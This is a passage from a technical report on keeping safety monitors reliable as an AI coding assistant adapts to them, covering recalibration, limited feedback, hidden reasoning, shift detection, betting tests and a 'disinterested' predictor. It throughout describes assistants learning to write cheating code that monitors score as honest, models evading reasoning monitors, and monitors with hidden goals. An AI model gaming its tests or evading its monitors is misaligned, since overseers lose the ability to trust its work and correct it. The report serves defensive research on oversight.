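A full round restores both kinds of limit for the frozen assistant. If the assistant then trains against the new monitor, the limits lapse again, and few AI systems meet the known conditions for repeated retraining to stabilise. The limits last longer if the developer uses the new monitor only after training and gives the assistant no access to the monitor's verdicts. Audits also depend on reviewers recognising cheats in the assistant's code, which becomes harder as the code gets more complex.

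### Recalibrating only the threshold

Changing the threshold takes much less work than retraining. If it is reset using a new set of acceptable answers from the frozen assistant, the ranking argument for the false-positive rate applies again, however much adaptation has changed the scores. This does not limit the miss rate, which depends on how well the scores still separate cheating from honest answers.

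If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average honest score. The miss rate is then $\Phi(2.33-d')$, where $d'$ is the last section's measure of separation.

| $d'$ after adaptation | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 1% | 25% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 | 1% | 91% |

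Recalibration is therefore enough when adaptation has moved all the scores but left honest answers and cheats well separated. A developer who recalibrates using only honest answers can't tell the first row from the last, because the false-positive rate is 1% in both. To check, the developer needs cheats found by random audit.

An intermediate option for a stacked monitor is to keep the base models and refit only the combiner on newly labelled answers. This can help if the probe has stopped separating cheats from other answers but the other base models still do, because refitting can reduce the probe's weight. The base models have not trained on the new answers, so their scores are already held out and the developer doesn't need folds. Refitting can't help with cheats that every base model misses.

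### Reserve monitors and limited feedback

Developers can also slow adaptation by revealing less about the monitor. If the assistant writes independent answers and may retry only once after a flag, the undetected rate can at most double, whereas 16 attempts could multiply it by almost 16.

A reserve monitor doesn't affect the reward, but it can still affect which version of the assistant the developer releases. If a team checks the reserve scores after every training run and changes the reward until they fall, it is selecting for low reserve scores. The team can reduce this pressure by using the reserve monitor rarely, but the monitor may still become less accurate. Earlier experiments found that training against one monitor can make others less accurate even when they play no part in selection.

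#### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods from statistics limit what developers learn each time they consult a test set. One is the reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in their 2015 work on adaptive data analysis. The developer asks for an average, such as a monitor's error rate, and the method computes it on both the training set and the test set. If the two values are close, the method returns the training value, which contains almost no information about the test set. If they differ by more than a tolerance, it returns the test value with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The method also adds noise to the comparison, which makes it harder to infer the exact tolerance.

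Suppose the method tolerates a gap of four percentage points between training and test error. If a monitor's error rate is 20% in training and 21% on the test set, the method reports 20%. If the rates are 20% and 30%, it reports about 30%, and the developer learns that the monitor has overfitted. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that only a limited number of questions expose overfitting. In their experiment on pure noise, where an ordinary reused test set had suggested 63% accuracy, the method correctly reported about 50%.

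The Ladder is a narrower remedy that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine learning competitions. It publishes a new error rate, rounded to a fixed step, only if a submission beats the best previous result by at least that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. A developer who tries small random changes to a monitor therefore can't tell which of them slightly improved the test result.

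The bit-counting argument from the section on reused test sets shows how much this helps. The table assumes 1,000 tests on 10,000 answers. For the reusable holdout, it assumes at most ten disagreements and replaces the noise with rounding to whole percentage points, so that the bits can be counted. For the Ladder, it assumes a starting error of 20% and steps of one percentage point.

| Feedback | What one test reveals | Total information | 95% margin |
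|---|---|---|---|
| Exact error count | The number of errors | Up to 13,288 bits | 68 points |
| Pass or fail | One verdict | Up to 1,000 bits | 18.7 points |
| Reusable holdout | Agreement with the training set, or a rounded test value | Up to 144 bits | 7.2 points |
| Ladder | No improvement, or a rounded new record | Up to 139 bits | 7.0 points |

Both methods rely on the test answers being representative of those the monitor will score. They reduce the developer's overfitting to the test set, but a test set collected from the old assistant is still a poor guide to the monitor's accuracy on the new one, even if the developer rarely uses it.

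#### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

In training guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the aim is to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read this reasoning. The guidelines, which do not cover deployment, also call for a live monitor that can alert a staff member and pause a training run.

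This approach treats the model's reasoning as a reserve signal, since the reward doesn't depend on it directly. OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of its research, but its tests found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's published safety assessment, which defines the decrease as the reasoning containing less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The Stack quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

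In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary text on unrelated subjects, and found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. A decrease in monitorability therefore doesn't mean misbehaviour became more common.

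The cause of the decrease is unknown. Graders had accidentally read the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. Rewards for final outputs can also change the reasoning, as they did in the experiments on feedback spillover. The results can't show how much the restriction helps, because nobody has compared Astra with an otherwise identical model whose graders read its reasoning. They are still evidence that a developer needs to keep measuring a reserve signal. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

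### Detecting that the scores have changed

A developer can't retrain a monitor every day, so it helps to know when the old calibration has stopped applying. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that needs no labels. It compares a classifier's most recent scores with a fixed set of reference scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic

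$$D = \sup_s\left|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(s) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|,$$

where $\hat F(s)$ is the share of scores no higher than $s$. If 90% of reference scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.2. The alarm sounds when $D$ exceeds a threshold set on streams that contain no change.

The main test used four safety classifiers that score prompts, and covered five kinds of change, such as paraphrased requests and mixed languages. Each run had a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, and a matching stream without the change. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm sounded only after the change and never on the unchanged stream. In the other 106, it sounded too early, or also on the unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

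The changed prompts were mostly harmful while the reference prompts were harmless, so the alarm had a large difference in scores to detect. Leong states that the test measures whether the alarm detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. This distinction is important for adaptation, because a monitor that gives cheating answers the same scores as honest ones produces no change to detect. A small part of the study shows the problem, using 22 prompts optimised to get low scores from one classifier. The alarm on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier, which the prompts were not designed to fool, scored them much higher than it scored the reference prompts, and its alarm detected them in 14 of 40 runs. This gives some support for watching several monitors' scores separately, though all the runs reused the same 22 prompts.

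Rare changes are also hard to detect. If a share $\pi$ of answers changes and the rest stay the same, the true difference between the two distributions is at most $\pi$. A new kind of cheat in 5% of answers can therefore raise $D$ by no more than about 0.05, apart from random variation, whereas one of Leong's alarm thresholds was 0.187. In simulation, the KS alarm detected at least 80% of the changes only once changed prompts made up 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 prompts. However, two runs of the same test on mixed harmless traffic gave CUSUM false-alarm rates of 6.6% and 100%, and Leong did not resolve the conflict.

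Ordinary variety in the traffic can also set off the KS alarm. When harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

#### Adjusting without new labels

Leong also tested whether the system could recalibrate itself after an alarm by giving more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The ideal weight for an input $x$ is

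$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

The weight for each old example comes from a logistic regression that learns to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifier's internal representations, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly, so every old example got the minimum allowed weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the adjustment did almost nothing, and no error message appeared.

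On jailbreak prompts from public collections, reducing the representations to 32 dimensions brought the share of prediction sets that contained the true label close to the 90% target. The share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this on the other kinds of change, or measure how often the sets contained both labels and so gave no usable verdict.

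These results carry no guarantee. The theory behind the weights assumes that inputs change but the label for a given input does not, whereas here the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. The theory also requires calibration examples that resemble the new ones. If the assistant invents a way of cheating that is absent from the calibration set, changing the weights cannot supply those examples.

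### Tests that stay valid however long one watches

Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. A developer who runs an independent test every day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Betting tests avoid this by limiting the chance of any false alarm, however long the testing continues.

Suppose the developer claims that at most 1% of passed answers are cheats, and audits passed answers chosen at random. An imaginary gambler starts with $W_0=1$ and bets against the claim at each audit. If $x_t$ is 1 for a cheat and 0 otherwise, the gambler's wealth becomes

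$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(x_t-0.01)\big),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result is known. With $\lambda_t=4$, each honest answer multiplies the wealth by 0.96 and each cheat multiplies it by 4.96. If the claim is true, no bet can make money on average, so expected wealth never exceeds 1. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 can then succeed at most one time in 20, since a higher chance would give an expected wealth above 1. This is Ville's inequality:

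$$P\left(\sup_t W_t \ge \frac1\alpha\right) \le \alpha.$$

The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Two cheats among the first seven audited answers are enough to trigger it. If the true rate of undetected cheating is 5%, the alarm comes after somewhat fewer than 100 audits on average.

The limit on false alarms holds if the chance of a cheat at each audit, given everything so far, is at most 1%. The argument doesn't assume exchangeability, so the assistant may change its answers at any time, even in response to earlier audits. Singh's mixture monitor, which stopped agents after too many violations, works on the same principle.

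*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a betting test to learned safety certificates for control systems such as robots. A certificate assigns each state a number that should not increase on average, and the gambler bets that the number will increase. Operators can also vary the alarm threshold over a fixed period. A stricter threshold at the start keeps the original false-alarm limit. A looser one detects problems sooner but allows more false alarms. Checking the certificate and updating the bet took 0.43 milliseconds per step on a robot policy. Cao and colleagues point out that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict that the system is about to enter an unsafe state.

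The guarantee weakens if the developer has to estimate the reference value. Leong ran a betting test on classifier scores. In simulations, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when it used the true average score, and up to 4.5% when it used an average estimated from 500 examples. With equal reference data, the KS alarm was faster on average than the betting test, at 27.5 prompts against 35.7. The corrected version of the study withdraws an earlier claim that the betting test was better at detecting weak changes, because that comparison gave the betting test more reference data.

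Limiting false alarms doesn't limit how long a real problem goes undetected. A test on audited labels can catch cheats that the monitor scores as honest, but it may need thousands of audits if the cheats are rare. A test on the monitor's own scores needs no labels, but it misses the same cheats the monitor does.

### Training the predictor without feedback from its own deployment

A monitor that is itself a capable AI system could have its own goals and give false verdicts to pursue them. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues, from the research organisation LawZero, addresses this risk. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

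The proposed predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed dataset. The dataset separates established facts from claims, so it records a web page's claim X as "this source said X". Training rewards agreement with the probabilities that the data support, and never rewards the effects of a released prediction. The predictor can still forecast those effects. Before releasing a prediction, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the log-odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. It withholds the prediction if the increase reaches a threshold. For instance, raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% increases its log-odds by about 0.69.

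#### How the bound works

A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would add more than an accepted amount of risk. In every band of predictors with similar training loss, the dangerous share is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training and at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ afterwards. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$, the bound introduced earlier. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply this share by 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

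The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many related questions while remaining accurate enough elsewhere to stay in its band. If 20 such errors were necessary, and each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. But errors in a neural network may be far from independent, because a single internal feature could lower many harm estimates at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that errors spread across many questions would usually raise the loss and move the predictor to another band. Since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, that reply works only if they are rare in the other band too.

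A small $C_{\text{bad}}$ depends on a condition called consequence-invariance. For example, a position on a line might move left or right at random, and predictions about the next move can influence that move. If the two directions are equally likely beforehand, then under consequence-invariance, training must treat mirror-image predictors alike. It therefore doesn't favour a predictor that steers the position towards +5 over one that steers it towards −5.

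#### What the argument assumes and leaves out

The proof takes several conditions as given:

- Some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training concentrates on dangerous predictors. The bound is useful only if this number is small.
- Designers specify the harmful event, and giving no answer is a safe default.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions so as to steer the predictor towards harm.

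Even a predictor that matches the ideal probabilities needs a separate check that it is safe behind the guardrail, because many individually acceptable releases could add up to a serious risk. Nobody can yet compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors in narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

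A developer could still retrain such a monitor on the adapted assistant's answers, and may include new observations in a larger dataset for a later training run. But the developer still may not choose between versions by their results in deployment, which restricts how they may use random audits.

The earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty about which explanation of the data is correct. It derives limits on the probability that an action violates a safety rule. These limits come from a search for cautious hypotheses that are still plausible given the data. A guardrail could use such a limit to reject an action while the system is running. The paper leaves open how to turn the theory into a practical guardrail.

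The LawZero bound covers only hidden goals that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse by people, or adversarial queries and prompt injection, in which someone writes an input to manipulate the model that reads it. A coding assistant produces this kind of adversarial input when it has learned to write cheating code that its monitor scores as honest. The monitor could have no hidden goals and still miss every such cheat.
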